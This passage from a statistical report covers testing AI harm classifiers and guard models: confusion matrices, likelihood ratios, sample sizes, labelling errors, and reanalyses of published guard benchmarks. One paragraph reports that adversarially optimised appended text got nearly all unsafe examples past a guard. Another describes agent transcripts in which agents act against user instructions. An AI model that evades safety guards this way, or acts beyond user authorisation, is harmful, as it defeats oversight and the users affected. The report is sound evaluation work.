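| True category | Labelled safe | Labelled hate | Labelled defamation | Labelled harassment | Labelled threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Hate speech | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Defamation | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
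| Harassment | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Threats | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Suppose a team reports "hate or defamation" as one category and "harassment or threats" as another. The classifier gives the label "hate or defamation" to 40% of the items in that category, 60% of harassment items and 10% of threats. If harassment is three times as common as threats, the classifier gives the label to 47.5% of the "harassment or threats" category, which is more than 40%, so the label fails. It would pass if harassment made up less than 60% of that category.

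To rule out failure for any mix of fine categories, the evaluator should merge the columns but keep a separate row for each fine category. Every fine category inside a group should receive the broad label at least as often as every fine category outside it. The grouping above fails this test because its broad label goes to 40% of hate speech, which is inside the group, and 60% of harassment, which is outside. Grouping harassment with hate speech and defamation passes, because that broad label goes to at least 50% of each member, 15% of threats and 2.5% of safe text. Grouping harms that the classifier confuses with each other is therefore safer than grouping by subject alone.

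If a classifier can give an item several labels, merging categories by adding their columns counts some items twice. A broad label applies when any of its fine labels does, so the evaluator needs the original set of labels for each item. In the first table of this section, the "harassment" and "threats" entries for threats add up to 135%, but only 80% of threats received at least one of the two labels.

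A higher overall score is not a good reason to merge categories. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proves that for nearly any table with three or more categories, at least one merge raises kappa and at least one lowers it. For example, a five-category table of the occupational status of British fathers and sons has a kappa of 0.182. One way of merging the five categories into two raises kappa to 0.406, and another lowers it to −0.282, which is worse than chance. Merging two categories raises kappa when the ratio of observed confusion between them to that expected from guessing is higher than the same ratio for all errors in the table.

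Harassment and threats in the original invented classifier easily meet that test, and merging them raises kappa from 0.36 to 0.47. The merger also removes both failed conditions, since the classifier no longer has to distinguish between the two categories. But the operator can no longer pick out threats for human review. Warrens cautions against redesigning categories on statistical grounds alone.

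All of this applies to merging an existing classifier's labels, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues did when they mapped Llama Guard 3 8B's hazard codes onto their seven categories. Their own small models learned the seven categories directly, so each model has its own matrix to test. Either way, evaluators should keep the fine-grained counts, because they can calculate a broad matrix from them but can't reverse the calculation.

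## How many labelled examples does each category need?

The lift and likelihood-ratio conditions concern a classifier's true rates, which a test set can only estimate. Fifteen examples of a rare harm can be enough to show that its lift is above 1. Showing that the classifier can tell that harm from another often takes 75 or more examples of each, and more still if the evaluator tests every pair or the reference labels contain errors.

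### Lift

Only recall has to be estimated from labelled examples. An operator can measure the prediction rate almost exactly by running the classifier over a million unlabelled stored outputs and counting how often it assigns a label.

Suppose the classifier labels 1% of traffic "threats", and it gives that label to two of an evaluator's ten real threats. A guesser with the same prediction rate would label each threat correctly with probability 0.01, so the probability of two or more hits is

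1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 = 0.004

The result is highly significant, although the classifier missed 80% of the threats. With five threats, a classifier that guessed would have a 0.049 probability of catching at least one. If the true recall is 20%, a test with 14 threats has an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

Showing that a category fails its lift condition is much harder. Getting no hits in ten threats doesn't show that the classifier does worse than chance, because a guesser with the same 1% prediction rate would also get no hits 90% of the time. The true recall could be as high as 26%, since a classifier with that recall would miss all ten threats about 5% of the time. An evaluator would need 299 threats without a hit to conclude with 95% confidence that recall is below the 1% prediction rate.

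Evaluators should use exact intervals for counts this small. In Berrar's example, a classifier finds three of five positive cases. The usual formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives a recall interval of 17% to 103%, while the exact Clopper-Pearson interval is 15% to 95%. With no hits, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. For two hits in ten, the exact interval is 2.5% to 56%, so the lift in the example above could be anywhere from 2.5 to 56.

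### Comparing two harms

A likelihood ratio compares two estimated rates, and when both harms are rare, each estimate may rest on few examples. Suppose the classifier assigns the label "threats" to 4 of 10 threats and 2 of 10 harassing outputs. The estimated ratio is 2, but so few examples are weak evidence that the true ratio is above 1, the value expected by chance.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the label were unrelated to the category. The classifier applied the label to six of the 20 items. There are 38,760 ways to choose six items from 20, and 12,180 of them include four or more threats. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.31, so the result is weak evidence that the true ratio is above 1.

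The number of examples needed depends mainly on the difference between the two true rates. A standard approximation for the number in each category is

n = (1.645 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two rates and p is their average. The constants are for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

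| Rate on the label's own category | Rate on the other category | Examples needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16 |
| 50% | 30% | 74 |
| 50% | 40% | 305 |
| 20% | 10% | 157 |
| 10% | 5% | 343 |

Fisher's test is slightly more conservative than the approximation and requires about 83 examples instead of 74 in the second row. Extra examples of the more common harm have limited benefit. Even with unlimited harassing outputs, an evaluator would need about 35 threats to tell 50% from 30%.

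*BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, shows how precisely 100 examples can measure a detection rate. For each harm category it scores, it reports the share of 100 harmful examples that each system detects. Llama Guard 4 detected 42.2% in one category, with a 95% interval of 33% to 52%. Even Qwen3Guard's perfect score on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has an interval of 96% to 100%. Most of the rates are averages over five runs, but the intervals are still about as wide as 100 examples would give, as they should be, because rerunning an example does not add a new one. With 100 examples of each of two harms and detection rates near 50%, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more.

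An interval for the likelihood ratio itself is more informative than a p-value. If the label goes to x of n items in its own category and y of k items in the other, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

√(1/x − 1/n + 1/y − 1/k)

Dividing and multiplying the estimated ratio by e^(1.96 × standard error) gives the lower and upper ends of a 95% interval. For 4 of 10 against 2 of 10, the interval runs from 0.47 to 8.6. The invented classifier labels 100 of 500 threats and 450 of 1,500 harassing outputs "threats", which gives an estimate of 0.67 and an interval of 0.55 to 0.81. The whole interval is below 1, so the classifier clearly fails on threats.

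The formula fails when x or y is zero. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to all four numbers. For 4 of 10 against 0 of 10, this gives a ratio of 9 and an interval of 0.55 to 147. Fisher's test needs no such adjustment and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.043 for the same counts. It is therefore safer to base the verdict on the test and use the adjusted interval only to show how uncertain the ratio is. If x and y are both zero, the data contain no evidence about the ratio.

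Another common method, the bootstrap, also handles zeros badly. It repeatedly resamples the test set and records how much the estimate varies, but it cannot produce an outcome that the test set lacks. Abdelnasser and colleagues had this problem when they tested whether an Arabic language model gave more unsafe answers to dialect versions of the same prompts. For suicide and self-harm in Syrian Arabic, four answers changed from safe to unsafe and none changed the other way. The bootstrap interval for that category's shift relative to the model's average excluded zero. However, an exact test of the change gave a p-value of 0.125, and they did not interpret the result.

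Their comparison also shows that a category's total size can be misleading. The category had 110 prompts, but only those whose verdict changed between versions gave information about the shift. If five or fewer verdicts change, the exact test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, even if they all change in the same direction.

All these calculations assume that the examples are independent. Ten paraphrases of one threat provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one example than of ten. Abdelnasser and colleagues kept all six language versions of a prompt together when resampling, so the versions did not count as separate evidence. An evaluator can do the same with paraphrases, or remove near-duplicates before testing.

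### Testing dozens of conditions at once

The seven harms that da Cruz Filho and colleagues use, plus "safe", give 8 lift conditions and 56 likelihood-ratio conditions. The 14 harms in BeaverTails, plus "safe", give 15 and 210. If every true ratio were exactly 1, tests at the 5% level would produce an average of up to 2.8 false failures among 56 conditions, or 10.5 among 210.

An evaluator who wants to show that every condition holds does not need to correct for multiple testing, but each condition has to pass its own test at the 5% level. The evaluator would be wrong to conclude that they all hold only if at least one condition is false, and that condition has at most a 5% chance of passing.

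The difficulty is getting a good classifier to pass every test. If the 56 tests were independent and each compared true rates of 50% and 30%, 74 examples per category would give each test an 80% chance of success, but the chance of passing all 56 would be about 4 in a million. Raising that overall chance to 80% would take about 220 examples per category. Real classifiers should need fewer because most pairs of harms differ by more than this, but the number needed depends on the closest pair.

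No test set can prove that a ratio of exactly 1 meets its condition, because sampling error always leaves slightly lower values possible. An evaluator willing to accept ties can instead choose a slightly lower limit in advance, such as 0.9, and test whether each ratio is above it.

Identifying which conditions fail does require a correction, because each extra test is another chance to report a failure wrongly. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 56 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/56, the next with 0.05/55, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It reports the conditions before that point as failures. The chance of wrongly reporting even one failure is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

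For the invented classifier, the two misnaming conditions have p-values below 0.0001. Holm's thresholds for the first two of six tests are 0.0083 and 0.01, so the evaluator can report both as failures. With the same rates but a tenth as many examples (50 threats and 150 harassing outputs), neither failure would be significant even at the uncorrected 5% level.

Very small categories cannot produce a significant result after correction. Suppose there are seven examples of each of two harms, and the classifier gives one harm's label to every example of the other harm and to none of its own. This is the most extreme outcome possible, but its one-sided p-value is 1/3,432, or 0.00029, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.00024 for 210 tests. Eight examples of each harm are enough, but only to detect a failure that extreme.

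Abdelnasser and colleagues used a more lenient correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, for 165 tests of language-model safety by category and dialect. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of making any. The largest p-value that counted as significant was 0.0064, about 20 times Holm's first threshold for that many tests. The method is reasonable for deciding which categories to investigate next.

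Many conditions will be neither proved nor disproved. One example is the comparison of 4 in 10 with 2 in 10, which an evaluator should report as undecided rather than as a pass.

### Choosing which examples to label

If threats make up 0.5% of traffic, a random sample needs about 15,000 outputs to include 75 threats. Sampling a fixed number from each true category requires much less labelling. It leaves the likelihood ratios unchanged on average, since they don't depend on the mix of categories. *Class Likelihood Ratios to measure classification performance*, in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, makes the same point about two-category classifiers.

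Lift depends on the mix of categories, so the evaluator must calculate it from each category's assumed share of traffic, not from the sample's totals. Those shares and the normalized matrix give the rate at which the classifier predicts each category, and dividing the category's recall by that rate gives its lift.

The result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate on safe text, because safe text is common. If the sample contains 300 safe outputs and the classifier labels three of them "threats", the exact interval for that rate is 0.2% to 2.9%. Even if the other rates were known exactly, the rebuilt lift could be from about 6 to 27. With 30 such labels among 3,000 safe outputs, the range narrows to about 10 to 17. An evaluator with access to the traffic can avoid this problem by measuring the prediction rate directly.

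Other statistics may also assume a random sample. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (Tamura, Itaya and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for several multi-category versions of that coefficient. Its formulas assume the items are a random sample from the population, so they do not apply directly to a test set with a fixed number of items per category.

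The practical problem is that nobody knows the true categories before labelling. A tempting shortcut is to sample by predicted label, for example by reviewing 1,000 outputs that the classifier labelled "safe", 1,000 labelled "harassment" and 1,000 labelled "threats". For the invented classifier, the expected results would be:

| Measure | True value | In the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on safe text | 97% | 44% |
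| Recall on harassment | 50% | 46% |
| Recall on threats | 20% | 39% |
| Threats given either harm label | 80% | 99% |

The classifier seems to catch nearly every threat because the sample includes almost none of the threats it missed. Of the 95,460 outputs labelled "safe", only 100 are threats, so a sample of 1,000 of them contains about one.

Weighting can correct the average. Each sampled output labelled "safe" represents about 95 in the traffic, and each one labelled "threats" represents about 1.5. But the estimate then depends heavily on how many missed threats the sample happens to contain. There is a 35% chance that it contains none, which would make the estimated catch rate 100%. One missed threat would make it about 81%, and two about 68%.

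Multiplying the two likelihood ratios between a pair of categories gives what Foulle calls a diagnostic odds ratio, which is useful even without weighting. For harassment and threats, it is (750 × 100) / (450 × 300) = 0.56. Sampling more or fewer items from any row or column multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so its expected value stays about the same. A value below 1 means that at least one of the two conditions fails, but a value above 1 does not show that both hold.

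In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used predicted labels to build a set of prompts for studying how language models refuse. They kept only prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, which removed 87 of the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. They then used Llama Guard 3's categories to select ten prompts for each of 14 harms. The method suited their purpose, but Llama Guard 3 would catch 100% of the harmful prompts if tested on this set, compared with 80% of the full 440.

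A better approach is to find candidates with something other than the classifier being tested, such as user reports or a different detector, and then label them by hand. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, took 200 conversations per category that their company's pipeline flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that it considered harmless. They weighted the results by how common each category was in production traffic, which was 0.88% for harassment. Suspicious conversations often turn out to be harmless, and harassment had as few as 16 positive examples under their detailed definition. The evaluator should therefore count positive examples after labelling and keep looking if a category has too few.

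### Errors in the reference labels

A wrong reference label puts an item in the wrong row of the confusion matrix. If labellers confuse threats with harassment, the threat and harassment rows each contain a mix of both, and the likelihood ratios between the two rows move towards 1.

Suppose the classifier gives the label "threats" to 50% of threats and 30% of harassing outputs, but 20% of the items in each row belong in the other. The measured rates are then

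- threats: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%
- harassment: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

The ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.35. In general, if a share e of one row and a share f of the other belong in the opposite row, the difference between the rates is multiplied by 1 − e − f. The number of examples needed is multiplied by roughly 1/(1 − e − f)², so here it rises from 74 to about 205 per category. The conclusion stays the same on average as long as e and f add up to less than 1 and the labelling errors are unrelated to the classifier's own.

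Labelling errors that involve a third category can reverse the test's result, especially for rare harms. Suppose labellers work through the 100,000 outputs in the example and find all 500 threats, but also mark 1% of the 98,000 safe outputs as threats. The "threats" row then contains 980 safe outputs and 500 real threats. If the classifier's true recall on threats is 20% and it labels 1% of safe text "threats", its measured recall is 7.4%. If it also labels 10% of harassing outputs "threats", the true likelihood ratio for threats versus harassment is 2, but the measured ratio is 0.74. A second check of every item that labellers place in a rare category would prevent most of these errors.

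Recent measurements suggest that such errors are common, though the rate varies widely by category. Berlin and Swanda had human annotators label 392 conversations using a detailed rulebook for each of three categories. Three annotators were not unanimous on 30.1% of conversations for non-violent crime, 4.3% for harassment and 2.3% for hate speech. The last figure is only nine conversations, but the benchmark they used has no hate speech category, so those nine could be a large share of the conversations relevant to hate speech.

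They also found that annotators often filed an item under a related category instead of judging each category separately. For example, one request asked for a note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs, and only two of four annotators marked it as harassment. The others probably thought of it as hate speech. In a test set that allows one label per item, these disagreements would mix the rows that the misnaming conditions compare.

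Dataset builders sometimes add errors of this kind themselves. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a safety dataset in which an item's main harm category is the one most annotators chose, with ties broken at random. Breaking ties this way is harmless for deciding whether text is unsafe, but it makes the category arbitrary for items on which annotators were evenly split.

Other studies report Cohen's kappa, which here measures agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts label 500 prompts and found a kappa of 0.89 across 12 labels. Both experts saw the same proposed category and only had to accept or reject it, so agreement would probably have been lower if they had chosen freely. The kappa was 0.71 for judging whether 1,440 responses were safe.

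Annotators agree less on harder material. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for whether a prompt is harmful, on a dataset designed to target borderline cases. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, average agreement on whether a response is harmful is 0.31, and it falls to 0.09 for responses expressing pity. Annotators for *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall but only 72.6% on responses. Most of these figures concern whether text is harmful, so they are little help in estimating how often annotators confuse one harm with another.

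Language models sometimes label more consistently than people do. In Berlin and Swanda's study, three models with the same rulebooks disagreed on 84 of every 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime, compared with 301 for the human annotators. But in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that six models considered between 13% and 81% of requests for advice in regulated fields and for automated decisions safe, depending on the model. The range was this wide partly because one model classified most of the requests as "dual use". For requests involving violence and similar harms, every model considered fewer than 10% safe. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared a model's labels with human ones and found less variation between categories, with kappas from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions.

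Language-model labels carry a further risk if the labeller resembles the classifier being tested. When both mistake the same threat for harassment, the item is counted as correct on the diagonal of the confusion matrix. This inflates measured recall, so a condition that fails can appear to hold however many examples the evaluator collects. To detect this, the evaluator needs human labels for at least a sample of the items on which the two models agree.

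## What do published harm classifiers show under these conditions?

Published figures rarely show a harm classifier doing worse than chance on a category. But some classifiers beat chance while missing nearly all the harmful content, and most publications omit some of the information needed for a full check. None of the studies discussed here tested its classifiers against the lift or likelihood-ratio conditions, so the lifts and ratios below are new calculations from their published numbers and carry the sampling error of their test sets.

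The studies classify different things:

- Da Cruz Filho and colleagues classify prompts, using seven harm categories.
- *SafeAtlas-VL* describes a guard for images, requests about images and the replies to those requests, with 15 harm categories.
- Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, had models look for five kinds of mistake in transcripts of AI agents at work.
- Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards on requests, statements and conversations. The guards only had to mark each one safe or unsafe.

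### Catching harm in prompts

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted a harm classifier that runs on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics card. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained six much smaller classifiers to reproduce those labels. The smallest neural networks have about 4 million parameters, and the largest classifier is a language model with half a billion. The test set has 6,361 prompts, 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless. Its labels come from the benchmarks that supplied the prompts, so a classifier that reproduces Llama Guard's mistakes is scored as wrong.

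The study gives the counts of blocked and passed prompts for three of the models:

| Classifier | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-billion-parameter student | 70.8% | 3.8% | 18.5 | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.6% | 4.8% | 15.2 | 0.69 |
| DistilBERT student (66 million) | 77.1% | 10.3% | 7.5 | 0.67 |

All three classifiers are far above chance as filters. The half-billion-parameter student model catches the least harm but has the highest ratio. Its lead over Llama Guard comes from 23 false alarms against 29, a difference well within sampling error.

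These totals cover all seven harms together. Each harm can be checked separately using the per-category F1 scores on the 1,176 prompts from the MLCommons benchmark. If a category's F1 is F, its recall is at least F / (2 − F), which is the recall when there are no false alarms. Any false alarms would require a higher recall to reach the same F1. Llama Guard's lowest F1 is 0.384, for illicit acts, so it correctly labels at least 23.8% of the prompts in every harm category. It gives a harm label of any kind to only 4.8% of harmless prompts.

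All 14 conditions that compare a harm category with safe text therefore hold. The classifier gives each harm label to prompts in that category at least 4.9 times as often as to harmless prompts. It labels 95.2% of harmless prompts "safe", compared with at most 76.2% of the prompts in any harm category, a ratio of at least 1.2. Most of the harmless prompts were designed to look harmful, so the ratios would probably be higher with ordinary safe text.

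### A large loss that the ratio misses

One experiment in the same study shows how little a chance test can notice. Only about 1,300 training prompts concern self-harm, while two thirds of the training set is safe. To compensate, da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave the examples of each harm extra weight, equal to the square root of the number of other examples divided by the number in the category, with a maximum of 12. For self-harm the weight comes to about eight. They then retrained one of the 4-million-parameter networks without the weights:

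| Measure | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 48.7% | 26.0% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 16.7% | 9.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 2.92 | 2.89 |
| Likelihood ratio of "safe" | 1.62 | 1.23 |
| Youden's J | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| F1 for self-harm | 0.573 | 0.196 |

The network's true positives fell by nearly half, but the likelihood ratio of a flag fell by only 1% because false positives fell by nearly the same proportion. The ratio for "safe" reflected the loss but still passes at 1.23. J fell by almost half.

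Self-harm would also still pass a lift test. Its F1 of 0.196 could mean a recall of only 11%, but if the score comes from the 1,176 MLCommons prompts, 100 of which are about self-harm, the lift is at least 1.28. An evaluator who checked only whether the network beat chance would accept both versions.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained each version once, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. They consider this effect too large to be noise, unlike the small differences they found when they changed the training data or removed their corrections to the teacher's labels.

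### Guards that flag almost nothing

Kang and colleagues provide a more demanding comparison. They extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policies in eight domains, including social media, finance and law. For each rule, they generated texts that break it and texts on the same topic that comply with it, so a guard cannot separate the two groups by topic alone.

For posts on the platform X, the study reports each guard's recall (the share of violations it flagged) and false-positive rate (the share of compliant texts it flagged) for each of 14 risks. A guard meets the condition for a risk if its recall is at least as high as its false-positive rate. Two of the 19 guards, both from OpenAI, have very different recalls but almost identical false-positive rates across the risks. One set of false-positive rates is probably a copying error, so both guards are left out here.

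The other 17 guards give 238 comparisons. The share of violations flagged is the larger of the two shares in 219 of them and the smaller in nine. Both shares are zero in the remaining ten.

Llama Guard 3 1B accounts for seven of the nine failures. It flagged an average of 44.3% of violations and 45.2% of compliant texts, so its verdicts on these posts were no better than chance. Its results elsewhere look the same. Its published recall and F1 imply that about 48% to 50% of the texts it flagged in each domain were unsafe, and about half of all the texts were unsafe.

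This undermines Kang and colleagues' finding that smaller guards are sometimes better than larger ones. One of their examples is that Llama Guard 3 1B has a higher average F1 than the 8B version, 0.485 against 0.423. Flagging half of all texts at random would give an F1 of 0.50 on balanced data, which is higher than both. Yet the 8B version is well above chance, since on X it flagged 53.5% of violations and 7.3% of compliant texts.

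The 1B model may also have been set up badly. In da Cruz Filho and colleagues' tests, it flagged only 11.5% of harmless prompts, and its average F1 for naming harms was 0.545, close to the 8B model's 0.556. POLY-GUARD's material is different, but a model that can name seven harms in one test should not perform at chance in every domain of another.

The two other failures are too small to count as evidence. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged 3.2% of the violations of one risk and 4.5% of the compliant texts, which is consistent with 4 of 124 and 6 of 132. Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught no violations of one risk and flagged about 0.1% of the compliant texts.

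Several guards passed but caught too few violations to be useful. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 0.6% of the violations of one risk and flagged 0.2% of the compliant texts, for a ratio of 3. MDJudge 1 caught an average of 1.6% of violations. Its false-positive rate rounds to zero for every risk, so its ratio is very large wherever it caught any violations.

The ten zero ties are examples of the unused-label problem, in which a guard can't fail on a risk it never flags. In finance, three guards caught no violations. Llama Guard 4 caught 3.8% of requests that would break the EU's AI Act, while Llama Guard 2 caught 53.4%. Figures in these domains are low partly because guards trained on hate speech and violence have no category for insider trading, and because Kang and colleagues deliberately rephrased the harmful finance and law requests to sound beneficial.

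Tracking both rates also changes how much newer classifiers appear to have improved. On Instagram material, the average F1 of the Llama Guard series rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 1.5% to 15.7%. For one risk on X, recall increased from 75.0% with Llama Guard 3 8B to 92.2% with Llama Guard 4, but the share of compliant texts flagged rose from 12.5% to 71.9%, so the likelihood ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.3. Averaged over all 14 risks, J fell from 0.46 to 0.36, which means Llama Guard 3 8B separates violations from compliant texts better than Llama Guard 4 does.

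A guard can pass the test on ordinary text and fail on text written to evade it. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five guards had all caught and appended text optimized to get them past a guard. IBM's Granite Guardian 5B then let through 98.9% of the examples from platforms such as Instagram and X. It had flagged 20.7% of compliant posts on X without added text. If attacked texts had their own row in the confusion matrix, the condition would fail badly, because this guard would classify them as safe more often than it does compliant posts. A fair comparison would also add such text to compliant posts, which might reduce false alarms.

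### Catching mistakes in agent transcripts

In each HINTBench transcript, an agent does an ordinary job, such as booking travel, with no attacker and no harmful request. In the risky transcripts, the agent makes a mistake with serious consequences. In one, it cancelled a meeting after the user told it not to. The transcripts average 24 steps.

Wang and colleagues gave 400 risky and 136 safe synthetic transcripts to six specialized guards and to general-purpose models. The figures for ShieldAgent below are worked out from its accuracy and F1 scores:

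| Model | Risky transcripts flagged | Safe transcripts flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 24.3% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.5% | 8.8% | 1.2 |
| ShieldAgent | 80.5% | 74.3% | 1.1 |
| AgentDoG-Llama-8B | 91.5% | 86.0% | 1.1 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 95.8% | 92.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1.3% | 0% | undefined |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.3% | 0% | undefined |

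Each of the six guards flagged a larger share of risky transcripts than of safe ones, so all six beat chance on the raw figures. But there were only 136 safe transcripts, so the evidence that any of them beats chance is borderline at best. Three of the guards flagged nearly every transcript, and the other three flagged almost none.

Ranking the guards by accuracy is misleading here. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B has the highest accuracy of the six, 73.3%, but a guard that labeled every transcript risky would have scored 74.6%.

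The guards ran with their own standard prompts, and several were built to judge harmful text, not an agent's bookkeeping. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the results as a measure of how well the guards transfer to a new task, not of how well they could do it after training.

### Naming the right harm

Misnaming conditions are the hardest to check, because checking them requires knowing which wrong labels the items in each category received. Per-category F1 scores do not include this information, but together with the number of items in each category, they put an upper limit on how often the classifier could have confused one category with another.

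Let a(j) be the floor under the recall of category j, as calculated above, and n(j) the number of its test items. At least a share a(i) of harm i gets the right label, so at most 1 − a(i) can get label j instead. Every such mistake lowers the precision of label j, so its recall has to be above the floor for its F1 to have the published value. Combining the two limits gives

LR(i,j) ≥ a(j) × (n(i) / n(j) + 1 / (1 − a(i)))

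For "physical harm" against harmful advice, this is 0.633 × (76 / 200 + 1 / 0.737) = 1.10, so the condition must hold. This conclusion depends on the classifier giving each prompt at most one harm label. Llama Guard 3 8B almost always does this, and gave two labels to only 13 of 25,997 harmful prompts in the main part of the training data.

The table applies this to Llama Guard's scores in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' study. The lift covers only the 1,176 harmful prompts, so safe text can't inflate it.

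| Category | Test prompts | F1 | Lowest possible recall | Lowest possible lift | Misnaming conditions sure to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 63% | 3.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 58% | 2.3 | 4 of 6 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 52% | 6.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 34% | 2.0 | 2 of 6 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 26% | 4.1 | 4 of 6 |
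| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 24% | 1.4 | 0 of 6 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 24% | 2.8 | 2 of 6 |

Every lift condition holds, even when safe text is excluded. At least 24 of the 42 misnaming conditions also hold, and adding the 14 against safe text, which all hold, brings the total to at least 38 of 56. The same calculation shows that at least 15 of the 42 hold for the half-billion-parameter student. The student's F1 scores are mostly lower, so more confusion is possible, but that does not show that it fails more conditions.

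The other 18 conditions for Llama Guard are undecided rather than failed, because the bounds assume the worst case, in which as many errors as possible fall on a single wrong harm. The study reports that most misses go to "safe", so the true ratios are probably well above the bounds.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues say that confusion between violent and nonviolent crime runs in both directions and accounts for much of the strongest models' remaining misnaming. Their scheme puts these crimes under "physical harm" and "illicit acts". Llama Guard still gives each label to its own category more often than to the other, with ratios of at least 1.15 and 1.12, so the pair passes. The confusion lowers the scores but doesn't make either label misleading.

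The pair most in doubt is harmful advice and illicit acts, with neither direction settled. The study reports that when models flag harmful advice at all, they often label it as illicit acts.

*SafeAtlas-VL* leaves much less doubt about misnaming. Its 8-billion-parameter guard has its lowest recall on "false beliefs", where it names 60 of 114 items correctly (52.6%). Any two recalls therefore add up to more than 100%, so all 210 conditions between the 15 harms hold.

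The largest single confusion gives a tighter limit. The guard gives any one wrong label to at most 26 items from a category, so for a category with n items that share is at most 26 / n. The eight categories whose sizes the paper states in its text have between 103 and 476 items. Among those eight, the largest possible share is 26 / 130, or 20%, and every ratio is at least 2.6. The guard's recall on each of the other seven is at least 65%, so at most 35% of the items in any of them can receive one wrong label. Every ratio in the matrix is therefore at least 1.5.

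The actual ratios are usually much higher. The 26 items are "unfair content" that the guard labelled "toxic content", and they make up 6.4% of the 405 "unfair content" items. The guard correctly labels 84.0% of the "toxic content" items, so the ratio for this pair is 13.

Wang and colleagues print full matrices in percentages for two general-purpose models, so each comparison can be made directly. They sort agents' mistakes into five kinds:

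- goal: doing something the user did not authorize
- capability: relying on a tool or permission the agent lacks
- factual: making a claim without evidence
- procedural: skipping a required check or confirmation
- state: losing track of what has been done or has failed

For each label, the table shows how often the model applied it to the kind of mistake it describes, and the highest rate at which the model applied it to any other kind.

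| Label | GPT-5.5: own kind | Highest other kind | Ratio | Claude Sonnet 4.6: own kind | Highest other kind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 55.3% | 16.4% (procedural) | 3.4 | 59.6% | 16.9% (procedural) | 3.5 |
| Capability | 26.2% | 8.5% (procedural) | 3.1 | 30.9% | 10.9% (procedural) | 2.8 |
| Factual | 17.6% | 8.8% (state) | 2.0 | 14.0% | 7.3% (state) | 1.9 |
| Procedural | 17.4% | 12.8% (state) | 1.4 | 12.4% | 9.4% (capability) | 1.3 |
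| State | 24.1% | 4.7% (capability and factual) | 5.1 | 47.4% | 11.4% (capability) | 4.2 |

All 20 conditions hold for both models, even though both perform poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels more procedural mistakes as "goal" (16.9%) than as "procedural" (12.4%), and neither model reports any mistake near the right step for more than 60% of factual errors.

The percentages fit row totals of 161, 149, 193, 201 and 274, which add up to the benchmark's 978 risky steps. With those totals, the 95% interval for the weakest ratio is about 0.9 to 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 to 2.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When each of the 20 conditions is tested separately at the one-sided 5% level, GPT-5.5 passes 19 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes 18. All three failures involve the "procedural" label. These results are somewhat optimistic because the steps are not independent. Many transcripts contain several mistakes, and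 all the synthetic ones came from 30 scenarios.

The matrices may also understate how often the models classify a mistake correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classifies 33% of the mistakes correctly in the matrix, but 45% in the study's main results. This is probably because the main results count a mistake as correctly classified if any prediction within three steps of it is of the right kind, while the matrix pairs each mistake with one nearby prediction, whatever its kind. Adding the missing matches to the diagonal would raise the ratios.

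### When the categories are at fault

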